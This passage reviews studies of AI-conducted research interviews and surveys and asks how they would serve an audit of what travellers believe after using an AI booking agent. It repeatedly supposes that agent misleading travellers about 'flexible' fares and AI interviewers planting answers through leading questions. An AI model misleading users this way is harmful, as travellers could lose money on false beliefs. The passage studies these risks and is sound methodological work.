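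Wuttke and colleagues think standard surveys often measure discrete facts more efficiently than interviews do. A traveller's belief about what will happen after cancelling is fairly close to a discrete fact. Wuttke and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by following a fixed question with a short probe, which seems to suit a belief audit. The auditor could count the answers to the fixed question and use the probes to find out how the agent was involved. The fixed question would have to come first. In the German study, the questionnaire came after the interview, and Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the interview may have influenced the answers.

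### Stress tests and the switch to a newer model

Before the main study, research assistants and members of the team pretended to be difficult respondents. They gave nonsensical answers or tried to sabotage the interview, then went through a checklist of things the model should not do. The researchers revised the prompt based on the results. They also tried the system on people from Prolific. Some complained that the voice interviewer interrupted while they were still thinking, so the researchers changed how long it waited.

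Respondents in the main study could report offensive or inappropriate remarks, and fewer than 1% did. These reports are a reasonable check for rudeness, but they wouldn't reveal an interviewer that politely suggests answers.

OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before Wuttke and colleagues planned to start their study. When they tried their prompt with the new model, the interviews became much worse. GPT-5 did not keep the conversation focused and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran far too long. The researchers went back to GPT-4o because they had already tested their prompt with it.

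They don't explain why the newer model did worse. They may have adjusted the prompt to suit GPT-4o. The prompt describes follow-up questions as a very important part of the interviewer's task, so a model that follows instructions more literally could easily overdo them and conduct a worse interview.

A prompt that passes its tests with one model may not work with another, so researchers have to repeat the tests after each change of model, even if the new model is better at most other tasks. The problems with GPT-5 were easy to notice, but a new model's might not be. For example, it might sum up vague answers with questions like "So you'd get your money back?", and some travellers would agree. If an audit finds that 12% of travellers wrongly expect a refund in March and 18% in June, and the auditor switched interviewer models in May, the booking agent may have become more misleading, or the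 new interviewer may have suggested the refund to travellers. The auditor can't tell which unless both models interview comparable travellers.

Researchers don't always control which model conducts the interview. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants opened a customised version of ChatGPT through their own accounts, with whatever access they had at the time. The researchers recommend checking beforehand that the interviewer behaves as intended with the kind of access participants will have. Testing it only from a researcher's own account may not be enough.

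### How the method developed

In 2023, the economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland published one of the first studies of this kind, *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, which examined why many people don't invest in the stock market. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, the interviews showed that many people believed investing required extensive knowledge and the ability to pick good stocks, a barrier researchers had previously underestimated. People's answers also predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later, so the answers must have been more than passing thoughts. This is better evidence than high ratings from respondents, though it doesn't rule out that the interview itself influenced the later choices.

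Chopra and Haaland's system divided the work among several copies of a language model, and respondents typically waited about six seconds for each question. Geiecke and Jaravel released a simpler open-source platform in 2024. It uses a single model, so questions appear almost immediately, and researchers can adapt it to a new topic by rewriting a small part of the prompt. Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* put the cost at about £3 to £4 per participant when researchers recruit through Prolific.

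Geiecke and Jaravel also tried to measure the quality of the interviews. In August 2024, they used GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) to conduct 20 interviews on seven topics, including housing, climate change and trust in government. Sociology PhD students graded each interview twice on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as good as an average human expert interviewing by text chat. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5. Graders often disagreed about the same interview, and the correlation between their grades was only 0.41. The graders also had to imagine the human expert, although a small later experiment included real human interviewers.

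Respondents were more enthusiastic. In the last week of June 2024, the same model interviewed 422 people in France about the upcoming parliamentary election. Afterwards, 49% said they would prefer an AI for a similar interview in future, 15% would prefer a human, and the rest didn't mind. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well the interview summarised their views at 3.3 on average. In another study, with 466 Americans, people wrote 142% more about what makes life meaningful when the AI interviewed them than when they typed into an empty text box.

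It is hard to tell from these measures whether the recorded answers were accurate. People might write a lot for an interviewer that agrees with everything they say, and rate it highly. Geiecke and Jaravel also asked respondents whether they had learned anything from the interview. Learning something may be a good sign in a study of the meaning of life, but an auditor would worry that a traveller who learned something about the ticket had changed their belief during the interview.

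Other researchers have used AI to conduct fixed surveys by telephone. In March and April 2025, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues tested a voice system on members of the SSRS Opinion Panel, which is meant to represent American adults (*AI Telephone Surveying*, 2025). Unlike the interviewers in Germany, the system had to read up to 123 questions word for word and decided only how to handle the answers. The paper describes the model only as a contemporary large language model. The lead researchers work for VKL Research, which built the system.

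That was still enough to cause errors. In March, some people answered "liberal" when the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", and the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. The developers changed it to ask for clarification in such cases. A similar error in a belief audit could be harder to notice. If a traveller says "I'd get something back", an interviewer might record that they expect a refund when they meant a credit.

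Many people also refused to take part. In April, the system called 104 panel members, of whom 70 picked up at least once. Of those 70, 29 hung up during the introduction, which included a statement that they were talking to an AI, and 30 completed the survey. Among people who answered at least one question, the share who finished rose from 32% in March to 73% in April. The researchers had improved the system, but they had also introduced a shorter questionnaire for some respondents. Among those given the long questionnaire, the April figure was 57%. The two surveys also covered different topics and took place on different days of the week, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the improvements.

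Researchers have also added AI interviewers to larger web surveys. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes an experiment from the survey organisation NORC with 1,800 participants. Chatbots asked people to elaborate on their answers and sorted open-ended answers into categories during the survey.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives researchers more control than a single model with a long prompt. They can fix the wording of the main questions and leave only the follow-ups to a model. A second model checks whether the respondent has already answered a question, refuses to answer it or has had enough follow-ups. If a question has already come up, a third model can reword it to reflect what the respondent said. An auditor could therefore ask every traveller "What happens if you cancel?" in the same words before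 the model improvises any follow-ups.

The platform can also run on the researchers' own computers with an open model, so no outside company can replace the model halfway through a study. The team used a fairly small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, in a pilot with 40 university students, reported in 2025. Researchers can test a new model or interview guide on respondents that the platform simulates. This should help catch an interviewer that asks too many questions, but simulated respondents may not react to a leading question as people would.

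### Anthropic Interviewer

The largest interview study so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic (2025), published on 4 December 2025, first tested the company's system, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. The company recruited them through platforms where people do small online tasks for pay, although all of them had another main job. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

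Anthropic describes the interviewer as "powered by Claude" but doesn't specify the version. The researchers gave Claude their research goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edited the draft. Claude then conducted the interviews and helped a human researcher analyse them, while a separate AI tool looked for common themes. In a belief audit, telling the interviewer that travellers are expected to misunderstand "flexible" would help it probe for the misunderstanding, but would also create a risk that it could suggest the misunderstanding to them.

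One result gives a reason to compare interviews with records of what happened. Of the professionals, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic had earlier analysed conversations with Claude and put 47% of tasks in the first category and 49% in the second. People may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. But Anthropic also points out that the two groups of users may differ, and that people may revise Claude's work after the conversation ends. An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by comparing each traveller's account with that traveller's conversation with the agent.

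Anthropic then invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked four set questions, according to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter article about the study. These included what AI would do for the respondent if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards this vision, and how AI could develop in ways that would go against it. The interviewer adapted its follow-up questions to the answers.

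The follow-up questions made a considerable difference. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Anthropic takes this as the hope behind the first answer, and it may well be right. But someone who wants help with emails could naturally mention family time when asked what that help would enable, whether or not they had thought of it before, and the transcript would look the same either way.

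Anthropic also used Claude to classify the interviews. Claude assigned each person one main wish, such as "professional excellence" (19%) or "time freedom" (11%), and as many concerns as they had mentioned, and rated their overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7. Someone who began by talking about emails and ended by talking about family could plausibly be assigned either of those wishes, so the percentages depend partly on how Claude handled such cases. People don't always agree on classifications either. When Geiecke and Jaravel compared labels for 38 of their own interviews, their language model's labels had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of two research assistants, while the two assistants' labels had a correlation of 0.75 with each other.

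Anthropic itself has raised some of the main objections to the method. The respondents were active Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about their hopes first, then about developments that would go against those hopes. This order may have led people to dwell on the positive and to describe tensions between the two. One such tension was that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to worry about becoming dependent on it.

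Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't explain everything, because such links were much stronger for some topics than for others. But the order may have had a stronger effect on those topics. Someone who has just described AI as a source of comfort, for example, may easily think of dependence when asked what could go wrong. Asking some people the questions in the opposite order would have been a better test.

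The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says Anthropic's claim to have run the largest qualitative study ever is plausible. It compares the study with the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide. But a large number of interviews doesn't correct for bias in who takes part. If an airline invited all its customers to talk about its booking agent, those who had stopped using it after losing money on a "flexible" ticket might never reply, however many others did. In Anthropic's study, Claude was also the interviewer, the classifier and the product that respondents used, so a company that copied the design for a belief audit would be using its own model to check its own agent.

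## Do people tell an AI interviewer what they think?

A belief audit depends on answers that match what the traveller believed. Researchers often judge AI interviewers by the length of the answers, because words are easy to count, but a long answer can still avoid the point. "No idea, I never read the conditions" is probably more useful to an auditor than a paragraph about the airline's website. A frank answer can also be wrong about the traveller's own mind. For example, a traveller might sincerely say they expected a refund when they booked, but have only worked this out when the interviewer asked.

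### Longer answers

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to an AI interviewer or to one of two human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts. All the interviews used the same chat window, and the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human. The students described one time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask. The AI interviewer ran on OpenHermes 2.5, the small model from the AInterviewer pilot, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

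On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the subject. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews, leaving 41 interviews, and revised the system.

| | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewer (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
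| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

Students wrote 65% more for the AI interviewer because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. Their individual answers were shorter, though that difference could be due to chance. The total also depends on how many follow-up questions the researchers allowed, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions.

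A sample of 41 is enough to detect very large differences, such as the one in speed, where the two groups did not overlap, but it is too small to show that the two kinds of interview are equally good. For specificity, the results are compatible with anything from human interviewers being better by 0.7 points on the five-point scale to the AI being better by almost 0.4. The comparison also depends on how good the human interviewers were, and there were only two. Guven and colleagues don't claim that the AI could replace an expert, and they suspect that text chat put the human interviewers at a disadvantage because it makes rapport harder to build. Nobody checked whether the students' stories were accurate.

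The first AI interviewers used by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, were less successful at getting people to say more. According to Nesta's *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?*, almost 200 interviews took only weeks, but many answers were a few words long and the chatbots asked too few follow-up questions. The researchers thought one interview by a human could produce as many valuable insights as dozens by an AI. However, they did not run a controlled comparison, and the AI interviews lasted about 15 minutes, while a typical human one lasts 30 to 60.

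Longer answers are also only slightly better evidence. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) had a language model rate how much each of 16,940 answers, from 343 interviews in 14 research projects, contributed to the published findings. Relevance to one of the project's research questions was by far the best predictor of this rating, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54. The coefficient was 0.05 for length and practically zero for clarity. This is partly expected, since researchers write their results sections about their research questions. An answer can also contribute to a paper's findings without being true. Still, these results are a good reason not to judge a belief audit by the length of its transcripts.

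Speaking instead of typing has a similar effect. In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026), an AI interviewed 252 people, who spoke, typed or could choose between the two. Spoken answers contained 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more themes. Participants reported being about equally willing to open up in each version, and 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

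Spoken interviews also add transcription errors. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly by people at a company that builds voice interviewers, cites an average error rate of about 11% of words for real-time transcription. Most of these errors are harmless, but one that turns "non-refundable" into "refundable" reverses the meaning. An auditor should keep the recordings and transcribe them again later. People also seem to round numbers more when they speak, so a traveller who would type 85% might say "ninety" when asked how sure they are.

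### Franker answers

The British Skills and Employment Survey has asked people about their jobs in face-to-face interviews since 1986. In 2024, the researchers also gave the same questionnaire to a separate sample, almost all of whom answered online. Face to face, 14% of people were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 23% online (Guillaud, 2026, *Qui pose la question ?*, citing a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor). The face-to-face figure for 2012 was 17%, so dissatisfaction had since either fallen slightly or risen by about a third, depending on which 2024 figure one uses. Francis Green, an economist who worked on the survey, attributes such differences to "social esteem" bias, in which people sometimes give a more positive account when another person is asking.

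The survey team's own account, *Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It compared the two sets of answers on 312 items. Before the survey began, colleagues marked the items on which people might want to make a good impression or sound positive. On 81% of the 167 such items tested, people were less likely to give the positive or respectable answer online, and the difference was statistically significant for 63%.

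However, Butt and colleagues did not randomly assign people to an interviewer or a website. The online respondents belonged to a panel that regularly takes surveys, and they made up only about 5% of the people originally approached, while the face-to-face response rate was 32%. Most of the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. But they also found differences on 49% of the items they had considered safe, so a wish to impress the interviewer is probably not the whole explanation. The team doesn't say which answers are closer to the truth, and there is no record to check the job satisfaction answers against.

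Other surveys also found that people's answers depend on how they are asked. *How social desirability bias impacts the expression of emotions* (Oceno) used American election surveys to show that people report less anger and fear to a human interviewer. After correcting for who took part, *Responding as Expected?* (2026) still found that Europeans expressed different attitudes towards immigrants and towards gay and lesbian people to an interviewer than on a form.

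The difference doesn't always go in the same direction. *Those Happy Numbers May Not Be Completely Real* (2026), a customer satisfaction study by the research firm CERC, found that 65% of people who followed a link in a text message were "extremely satisfied", compared with 49% of those interviewed by phone. CERC thinks this is because people who bother to click a link tend to have stronger opinions. A company that switched from phone calls to an AI interviewer reached through a link could see reported satisfaction rise even if its booking agent hadn't improved.

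None of these surveys used an AI interviewer, and it is unclear whether one is more like a person or a form. Unlike a form, an AI interviewer thanks people and asks them to explain their answers, which may bring back some of the pressure to make a good impression. Tirumala and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. They also cite research in which automated keypad phone surveys produced more extreme positive answers than other methods. So removing the human interviewer doesn't guarantee less flattering answers.

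Studies of AI interviewers mostly rely on what people say about their own comfort. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. Others gave shallower answers because there was no human listener to make an effort for. In the telephone surveys by Leybzon and colleagues, which included questions about personal finances, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as they would be with a human. Only six people in the second survey, and none in the first, said they were more comfortable with the AI.

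In *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*, Nesta later tried out an AI interviewer with five parents of young children. They generally found it safe and non-judgemental, but they only discussed how they would feel about its questions and did not have to talk about their own experiences. Even people who do answer personal questions may be comfortable because they can leave things out without anyone noticing.

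In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and many shared more personal information than they needed to. Some participants could edit the transcript afterwards, and those who had an AI's help left less identifying information in it without reducing the quality of the data. Editing would be a useful safeguard in a belief audit, but a traveller who rereads "I'd get my money back" might start to doubt it and change the answer. It would be safer to let travellers remove names and personal details and have them add any second thoughts separately.

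People may also hold back because a machine keeps a record. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, 15 of 66 participants had concerns about privacy, and the researchers had no control over what ChatGPT stored. For a traveller, admitting "I never read the conditions" is embarrassing in front of a person, and it could also weaken a claim for compensation if the airline can read the transcript. An auditor who wants honest answers probably has to promise travellers that the airline will not see who said what, and must keep that promise.

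### Truer answers

People can answer every question honestly without telling an interviewer what the researcher wants to know. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour. It asked each person ten open questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Afterwards, participants chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, such as how to divide something or which of two obligations to honour. GPT-5 then predicted these choices from the transcripts.

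GPT-5 predicted a participant's answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the complete interview transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. The interviews therefore made practically no difference to accuracy, and neither did replacing the AI's follow-up questions with the same four questions for everyone.

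To check whether GPT-5 had overlooked something in the transcripts, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined its mistakes on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of the mistakes, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's actual choice rather than another option. It also checked each person's transcript against each of these dilemmas without knowing anyone's choices. Only 9 of the 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma turned up an explicit statement about that kind of situation.

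Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than the way they decide. The claim about traits has less support than the claim about decisions. When the follow-up questions were added, the model's success at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality type rose from 33% to 54%, with two guesses allowed. But its predictions of the "Big Five" personality traits hardly improved, from 60% to 62%. The Myers-Briggs improvement is also rather uncertain because the study included only 46 people.

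This experiment was about predicting choices and did not test honesty, but it is a reason to avoid general questions in a belief audit. A traveller who talks at length about being careful may still have skimmed the message about the ticket. If nobody asks about cancelling, a longer interview probably won't reveal what the traveller believes about it.

By contrast, in Chopra and Haaland's stock-market study, what 381 people said in 30-minute text interviews did predict what they did months later. One likely reason for the difference is that these interviews covered the same kind of decision that the researchers later checked, whereas Su and colleagues asked people about their lives in general and then tested them on unrelated dilemmas.

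Still, a successful prediction only shows that the answers were informative on average. Someone who stays out of the stock market from habit might tell the interviewer that investing takes expertise, and then keep staying out. The prediction would be correct even though the stated reason was not the real one.

A booking company could run a similar check fairly cheaply. Some travellers will eventually cancel, and those who told the interviewer they expected a refund should be more likely to ask for one than those who expected a credit. If both groups ask for refunds equally often, the interview probably did not measure a belief that matters. But the check requires the auditor to leave some travellers' mistaken beliefs uncorrected, which is hard to justify if they could lose money.

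### When an AI asks about an AI

In most of this research, the interviewer had no connection to the subject of the interview. In a belief audit, an AI asks people about another AI, and they may well assume that the two are the same system or belong to the same company. Some people might then tone down their complaints, as they might when a waiter asks about the food, while others might take out their anger at the other AI on the interviewer.

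None of the studies described here measured whether people are polite to an AI interviewer in this way. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* came close, because a customised version of ChatGPT interviewed half of the participants about their use of tools such as ChatGPT at work. But no human interviewer asked anyone the same questions, so we can't tell whether people held back criticism. Participants did criticise the interviewer afterwards, but in a separate form rather than to the AI itself. Nineteen of the 66 found its questions too generic, and 25 leaned towards a human interviewer, compared with 13 towards the AI.

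In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, one participant told the AI interviewer that using AI tools had "many downsides". Some people are willing to criticise AI to an AI, but one example can't show how many others withheld criticism. A proper test would randomly assign users of the same agent to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a plain form, and compare how often they blame the agent.

Politeness probably affects answers to "What happens if you cancel?" less than answers to "Did the agent explain the ticket well?", because the first question doesn't invite criticism of the agent. It could matter more when the interviewer asks where the traveller's belief came from. A polite traveller might reply "I must have misread it" even if the agent's message was misleading, and the auditor would then record the mistake as the traveller's. Comparing the reply with the agent's message would help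 catch this.

Guillaud quotes Mallory Durran of Nesta, who says that people sceptical of AI gave short answers even to the foundation's newer AI interviewer, while others found it less judgemental than a person. Travellers who distrust AI because an agent misled them may therefore give the least informative interviews, even though the audit most needs their accounts. A majority of respondents in Chopra and Haaland's study preferred an AI interviewer to a human one, but people who dislike AI may never have agreed to take part.

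### People who don't answer, and chatbots that answer for them

Even perfectly honest answers can give the wrong total if the wrong people are missing. Suppose a booking agent misled 200 of 1,000 travellers. If 30% of those it misled agree to an interview, and 60% of the others do, the auditor interviews 60 misled travellers and 480 others. The audit then finds false beliefs in 11% of travellers, although the correct figure is 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

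Survey researchers usually correct for missing people by giving more weight to respondents who resemble them in age, education and so on. That only helps if, for example, a misled 30-year-old is as likely to agree to an interview as any other 30-year-old. CERC found that weighting did not fully remove the difference between its two groups of customers. Unlike most survey researchers, a belief auditor also has the agent's conversations with the people who refused. If the agent used the word "flexible" much more often with them than with those who agreed, the auditor knows that the interviews are likely to understate the problem.

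In many studies, we can't tell who is missing from the sample. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* analysed only people who had completed and submitted everything, and the researchers did not record how many people they invited or how many gave up. Its finding that 91% rated the experience positively therefore covers only people who finished. Nesta also warns that AI interviews can exclude people who are nervous about AI or lack the necessary technology.

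People can also take part but skip questions. In the comparison by Guven and colleagues, both groups of students had a button for skipping a question. Five students used it, 22 times in all, and all five were talking to the AI. They may have felt less rude refusing a machine, thought of the interview as a survey, or grown tired of follow-up questions, since the AI often asked as many as it was allowed to. Five students are too few to tell which. In a belief audit, skipping may be better than guessing, for example when a traveller has no idea what happens after cancelling. But the auditor has to count a skipped question as missing data, not as evidence that the traveller had no false belief.

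A more recent problem is that respondents can have a chatbot answer for them. Some participants in Nesta's first trials treated the interview as a test of their knowledge and looked up the answers with a search engine or ChatGPT. Nesta points out that researchers who ask about a government scheme would then overestimate how well the public understands it. Similarly, if the traveller in a belief audit pastes the fare conditions into ChatGPT and correctly replies "You get a credit", the auditor never learns about the mistaken belief. The interviewer could say at the start that the interview is about what people think now and that wrong answers are fine, though this might make travellers suspect a trick.

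Guven and colleagues avoided the problem by having students come to the university for their interviews, but an airline can't do that with its customers. Su and colleagues found that three of their 46 participants had submitted answers rewritten by a language model. One had dictated the answers first, and another submitted summaries. Leaving these three out changed none of the conclusions. Someone who uses AI to tidy up dictation may still be reporting their own belief, so an auditor shouldn't necessarily throw out every answer that sounds machine-written.

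In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, participants submitted ChatGPT's summary of their interview, and the researchers did not systematically collect the conversations. They acknowledge that the summaries may not preserve what people said. That may be acceptable for opinions about software tools, but in a belief audit, nobody could check the recorded beliefs without the original words.

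## Does being interviewed change what people think?

An honest answer may describe a belief that the person formed during the interview. Suppose the traveller says "I'd get my money back", and the interviewer asks "What makes you think so?" The traveller looks for a reason, finds only the word "flexible", and says "Actually, I'm not sure." The interviewer suggested nothing, and the traveller told the truth both times. But the traveller bought the ticket expecting a refund, and an auditor who records only the final answer will miss that.

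Asking people for reasons can change their view by reminding them of things they had not taken into account. A traveller who believes a "flexible" ticket is refundable might remember a friend who lost money on a cancelled flight, which could weaken the belief, or a refund from the same airline last year, which could strengthen it. Giving reasons can also commit people to what they have said. After explaining that "flexible" obviously means refundable, the traveller may be embarrassed to back down, and a vague impression may become a firm claim.

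Being asked for reasons can also show people how little they know. People overestimate how well they can explain everyday things, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and they lose confidence when they realise this. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which people supported a policy less after trying to explain how it would work. But it also cites Crawford and Ruscio (2021), who tried three times to replicate a well-known experiment of this kind and failed each time.

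These mechanisms have opposing effects, so an auditor can't tell from theory alone whether questioning will hide false beliefs or add to them.

### The Ohio State and Houston experiment

The most direct evidence on AI interviewers comes from Austin and colleagues. In December 2024, they asked 2,243 American adults whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally "if certain requirements are met", and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. People answered on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the survey:

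- the two scale questions and nothing else (the control group)
- each scale question, followed by "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- each scale question, followed by an AI interview
- an AI interview on each issue, followed by the scale question
- AI interviews only

The researchers told the AI to ask up to three follow-up questions on each issue to probe for specific reasons, gauge how strongly people held their views and find out whether they were open to counter-arguments. At the end of the survey, after some questions about politics and personality, everyone answered the two scale questions. Most had already answered them once, so the researchers could see who had changed their answer.

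The table shows how people who explained their first answer differed from the control group. "Extremity" is the distance from the middle of the scale, so a positive number means people moved away from it. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Difference from the control group | After one fixed "why" question | After an AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Share who changed their answer, immigration | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
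| Share who changed their answer, tariffs | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Change in extremity, immigration | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Change in extremity, tariffs | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

In their preregistration, the researchers expected that people who explained themselves would give more consistent answers and that AI interviews would probably make views less extreme. When the interview came after a first answer, people's answers were instead less consistent and their views more extreme.

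The shift towards the extremes is small, though. An average of 0.064 is equivalent to 64 more people in every 1,000 moving one step outwards than moving one step inwards. The figure for tariffs is also less certain than it appears in the table. An interval centred on 0.045 with an upper end of 0.090 should start at about zero, so the printed lower end of 0.02 may be a misprint.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the AI. On immigration, the single fixed question made people more extreme by almost the same amount as the whole interview, although the fixed question's interval just includes zero. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a press summary of the experiment from IDEA at The Ohio State University, gives the result for the AI interview but leaves out the one for the fixed question. The AI does seem to have made more people change their answers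 than the fixed question did. But it also asked more questions, and people wrote more than twice as much in reply, so a longer list of fixed questions might have had the same effect.

The questions were not entirely neutral either. Asking whether someone is open to counter-arguments encourages them to think of some or to hold their view more firmly. One respondent strongly disagreed with letting undocumented immigrants stay, and the AI asked about possible exceptions in three messages in a row. The respondent replied, "I do not recall China offering me an exception." A language model that checked the interviews flagged the AI for pushing back against respondents' views in about 5% of them and for correcting respondents in about 6%. After looking at the flagged cases, the researchers thought these figures were probably too high.

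### When the interview came first

People who had the AI interview before answering the scale question were more supportive of a legal way to stay than people who answered it straight away, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (0.13 to 0.57). The interview made no such difference on tariffs.

The cause of the shift on immigration is unclear. People interviewed first also began with a different question, an open one about what they thought of the idea. Then, before they saw the scale, they were asked in a preamble to summarise their thoughts "now that you have discussed this and thought it through". Being told that you have thought something through may make you want to give a more moderate or generous answer.

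Two of the published interviews suggest another explanation. In both, the AI asked what requirements the respondent had in mind. One person listed having no criminal history, going through the proper channels, and working or studying. Someone who has just made such a list may read "if certain requirements are met" as "if *my* requirements are met", which is much easier to agree with. The tariff question has no clause like that for people to fill in. If this is what happened, the interview changed how people understood the question and may not have changed their views on immigration.

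The tariff results also have more missing data. A "next" button appeared while some people were still talking to the AI about tariffs, and they apparently clicked it because they thought they had finished. In the control group, 97% completed this part of the survey, compared with 89% of those interviewed after answering and 84% of those interviewed first.

In an appendix result, people who were neutral on tariffs were more likely to write that they didn't know enough to say when they got the fixed "why" question than when an AI interviewed them. The AI interviews seemed to lead neutral people to state more definite positions, though the evidence is weak because only 161 respondents were neutral on tariffs. This is especially relevant to a belief audit because "I don't know" is often the accurate answer to a question about fare conditions, and an interviewer who keeps asking may lead people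 to guess instead, with answers like "I suppose I'd get a refund".

Austin and colleagues checked whether the effects of questioning depended on personality, education, party and other traits. Such patterns could help an auditor identify people who are easily swayed and treat their answers with more care. Of 588 comparisons, 22 were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

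### Do other experiments agree?

Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, had some respondents in the UK give reasons before they stated their opinions on six political issues. This had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarised the opinions were. The order of the questions may explain why the results differed from those in the US. The Americans who became more extreme had already picked an answer when they were asked for reasons, so "why?" may have sounded like a demand to defend it, whereas Blumenau's respondents had not yet committed to one.

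Researchers are also more likely to see a change if they let people revise an earlier answer, according to *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023). That can't explain the American results by itself, because the control group could also revise their answers. But people who have just thought of something new are more likely to revise theirs.

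These experiments were all about political attitudes, but the traveller's belief concerns a matter of fact. The closest evidence on such beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In April 2024, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 2,036 Americans, who rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. The researchers then picked a theory that each person believed fairly strongly. Some people discussed it with Chip, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that played a "street epistemologist", someone who asks people how they arrived at a belief without arguing with them. Others, without a chatbot, wrote down either their reasons for believing the theory or their reservations about it. Another group wrote down reservations about an ordinary statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

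Belief was weaker in all four groups afterwards, and no two groups differed significantly. The chatbot reduced belief barely more than asking people to write down their reasons did. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, the two effects differed by less than 0.03 points on the 11-point scale.

Surprisingly, people became less sure of a theory after listing reasons *for* it. But we can't tell how much of the drop came from reflection. The researchers had picked beliefs with fairly high ratings, which tend to be a bit lower the second time anyway, and no group rated a belief twice without reflecting on it in between.

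Chip was also far from neutral. Its instructions were to guide people towards noticing contradictions in their beliefs, "gently challenge" their assumptions, and finish by summarising where they had shown willingness to reconsider. One participant, called Francis, believed that someone had murdered Jeffrey Epstein to protect his associates. When Chip asked how Francis would react to evidence for the official cause of death, Francis replied that undeniable proof would have to be accepted. Chip included this in its summary, and Francis then returned to the survey to rate the theory again. Almost anyone would agree to accept undeniable proof, but hearing that agreement repeated just before giving a rating may make a lower number seem more reasonable. An interviewer in a belief audit could easily have the same effect by summing up a traveller's doubts before asking how sure the traveller is.

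People who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate did not change significantly. Meyer and colleagues suspect that this question actually measured how confident people were. If so, questioning would weaken less confident beliefs first.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested more directly whether elaborating on a belief changes it. Most participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, wrote about the evidence for it and then rated their belief from 0 to 100, all before an AI tried to talk them out of it. One group gave the rating before writing about the evidence. That group averaged 82.5, while comparable people who wrote first averaged 80.5. The difference could easily be due to chance, and writing about the evidence could plausibly have had any effect from lowering belief by 5 points to raising it by 1.

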